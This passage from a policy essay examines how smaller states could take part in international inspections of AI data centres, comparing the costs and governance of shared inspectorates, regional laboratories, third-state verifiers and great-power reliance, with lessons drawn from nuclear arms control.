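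The United States and China, the two countries with the most chips, have mainly talked to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to set up a dialogue that would meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a channel between them on AI safety. Before the November talks in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aims included sharing good practice on testing advanced models and warning each other of serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

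Afterwards, Bessent said that both sides had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Other governments therefore can't tell whether the guardrails will include any checks, or whether those checks would cover data centres on their territory.

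| Initiative | Who takes part | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' call | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Nothing binding |
| WAICO | 29 founding states, including China | A founding treaty, with no inspections among its reported aims |
| UN panel and dialogue | Scientific experts; governments and other groups | Assessment and discussion |
| US–China talks | Two states | Announced promises, few details |

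None of these initiatives gives anyone the right to inspect an AI data centre. The most demanding rule in force, the US export rule, is a national law that affects host states such as Malaysia without giving them a vote.

American policy could also change which states are hosts. At the same press conference, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If his government made this a rule, many states would lose the operators behind their largest projects, and outsiders would lose their main reason to inspect there. As of 21 November the remark had not become a rule, and it is hard to reconcile with the export rule, which gives American-owned sites abroad easier access to chips.

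### Five ways to share the work

States that can't do their own monitoring could rely on one of several arrangements, which differ in who pays and in who holds the evidence when two governments disagree.

| Design | Who pays | Who sees the data | Can a small state check the checker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common inspectorate | All members, with rich states paying most | Its staff; members see what the rules allow | Partly, through votes and access to evidence |
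| Regional laboratory | Neighbouring states and donors | The laboratory and the states that own it | Yes, if it has staff there |
| Trusted third state | Mostly the third state | Its officials, and perhaps its allies | Only if another state repeats the work |
| Great power | The great power | Its agencies, which choose what to share | Rarely |
| Aid or model access in return for monitoring | Donor or developer | Usually whoever pays | It can see whether the benefits arrive, but not how others use its data |

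#### A common inspectorate

Membership dues would be a small obstacle to joining. Inspecting every data centre above 10 megawatts as often as the IAEA inspects nuclear sites would take up to 3,050 visits a year. If each visit took three people five days, that would be 45,750 working days, or the work of about 230 inspectors. At an assumed $150,000 each for pay and travel, they would cost about $34 million a year. If the inspectorate divided this cost among its members as the United Nations does, with a minimum share of 0.001%, the poorest would each pay about $340 a year. Instruments, computers and a verified data centre would cost extra, but the poorest members' share would still be small.

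Voting power matters more than dues. Daley's main example is a technical secretariat governed jointly by the United States and China. It would receive limited records of chip use, compare them with lists of chips and ask for access when something looked wrong. He deliberately limits the example to two countries and notes that a real regime would need help from other states that host chips. If only the United States and China governed the secretariat, a host state such as Malaysia would be supplying evidence to a body in which it had no say.

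Small states could use a safeguard from laboratory practice, in which two laboratories analyse the same sample separately. Inspectors who record a data centre's electricity use could leave a sealed copy of the data with the host government. If the host disputed the result, it could send the copy to experts in another country. The host would need a safe and a list of experts, much less than it would need to do the analysis itself.

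#### Regional laboratories

Neighbouring states could share a laboratory that none of them could afford alone. Twenty specialists at $50,000 each would cost $1 million a year, or $100,000 for each of ten states, not counting computers and instruments. They could test models in the region's languages and train officials from each state. The leaders' call already gives regional organisations a role in developing common standards, and China has offered to work with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

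The states that own a regional laboratory could supervise it more easily than a distant agency, but its staff might hesitate to embarrass one of those states. In South-East Asia, for example, staff might have to investigate a Malaysian data centre while Singapore was competing with Malaysia for the same investors. If the laboratory depended on donated chips, its staff might also find it awkward to report on the donor's companies. A regional laboratory would be better suited to training and model testing than to deciding whether a member state had cheated.

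#### A trusted third state

The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes Australia as a leader in AI verification. Australia has no leading AI developer, so its inspectors would have no domestic company to protect and little use for a rival's secrets. It also hosts 21 facilities of the network that monitors the nuclear test-ban treaty, the third most of any country. In 1996, when negotiations on that treaty stalled because one state could block a consensus, Australia took the text directly to the UN General Assembly.

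The Lowy Institute article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it suggests Australia as one contributor to a common body. Australia has little capacity to verify AI yet. Its AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million over four years, or about A$7.5 million a year, which is unlikely to cover other countries' inspections too. The institute has no explicit duty to verify anything, and the office that handles nuclear and chemical verification has no AI remit.

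Small states could reduce the problem of alliances by having a pair of third states with different partners each do the verification. Australia and Kazakhstan, for example, both signed the leaders' call, but only Kazakhstan is among WAICO's reported founders. If both reached the same result, it would be more convincing than a result from either alone, though Kazakhstan would presumably have to build most of the expertise first.

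The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits Britain and Norway to explore a narrower kind of cooperation, in which their national bodies would share good practice on AI security and testing. Both countries are rich, and neither gave the other a right to inspect. But such an exchange costs little, and a less wealthy state could ask to send one of its own testers.

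A host without specialists can still contribute a working data centre, which inspectors lack. The Lowy Institute article suggests voluntary trials of power monitoring in Australia, which has 160 data centres and 90 more in development. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing ideas later used in the nuclear test-ban system, but he wants AI trials to move much faster. A state that hosted a trial could learn how the equipment works before anyone used it to accuse a company on its territory.

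#### Reliance on a great power

This design needs the least new spending because a great power already has satellites, intelligence agencies and leverage over chip makers. It also leaves the small state with the least independent evidence, as Singapore and Malaysia found in the Megaspeed case.

A great power that is right about a violation may still have reasons to describe it selectively, for example to protect a source or to keep out a competitor's products. A state that can compare American and Chinese information is in a better position to judge the claim, but few states will be important enough to both powers for both to share what they know.

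#### Aid or access in return for monitoring

A developer or donor could also offer a host state's people training, chips or remote use of a restricted model if the state admits inspectors and keeps good records. This bargain addresses the motives that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom stressed, because it gives the state something to lose by cheating.

The benefits have to be large and reliable enough to persuade states to take part. InfoCom reports that Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places for AI training and seminars. Divided evenly among about 130 countries, that is fewer than 40 places each, and many would presumably go to people who will never inspect a data centre. Access to a restricted model is more useful to a cyber-defence team, but good conduct did not protect users from the June 2026 order. A host would be unwise to accept permanent inspections in exchange for access that another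 government could cancel at short notice.

The bargain could also put pressure on the host state. If a poor country's hospitals depend on a foreign model, its government may feel unable to refuse an unreasonable inspection. The agreement could reduce this risk by requiring a notice period before access ends and having a neutral body decide whether the host has broken its terms.

### Who controls the inspections

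Monitoring gives power to those who do it, because they choose where to look and may also decide what counts as a violation. If only a few rich states can monitor an AI agreement, the other states could be left to fill in forms and make complaints that nobody has to answer.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have a good precedent for this worry in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows five states to keep nuclear weapons for the time being and requires the other members to accept inspections. The five promised to negotiate disarmament, but all still have their weapons. India rejected the treaty as discriminatory and built a bomb, yet in 2008 the main nuclear exporting states exempted India from their usual trade restrictions. Other governments could reasonably conclude that India had benefited from refusing to join.

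An AI agreement could repeat this pattern if the United States and China exempted their own laboratories while inspectors searched rented server halls in Johor. Excluded governments might then decide that acquiring a powerful model was safer than obeying the rules.

Defenders of monitoring can reply that powerful states already watch everyone else. Without a common system, the evidence stays with American and Chinese agencies and with companies such as Nvidia. Shared inspections would at least give a host such as Malaysia findings it could use in an argument with Washington. A state also can't protect itself by staying out of the system, since someone who steals a model in one country can use it to attack power grids in another.

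This reply is convincing only if small members have some power over the process. At the Shanghai conference Guterres said that every nation needs "a seat at the table", but an accused government would also need the right to see the evidence against it, including the readings, time to answer before the inspectors publish a finding, and a second analysis by people it helped to choose. Small states should also be able to request inspections of large states on the same terms as large states can request inspections of them.

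Small states also need to be present when members decide how much proof is enough. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much doubt that government would accept, not a calculation about earthquakes. In an AI agreement, a powerful member could treat every possible way of cheating as a reason to demand more access to a weak host, yet call the same access excessive at home.

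Fair inspections wouldn't make enforcement fair, because a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself or an ally. But inspections could still reveal unequal treatment. If inspectors chose sites in proportion to each site's computing power, 82% to 90% of visits would be in the United States and China. A government with no AI specialists could check this by counting the visits.
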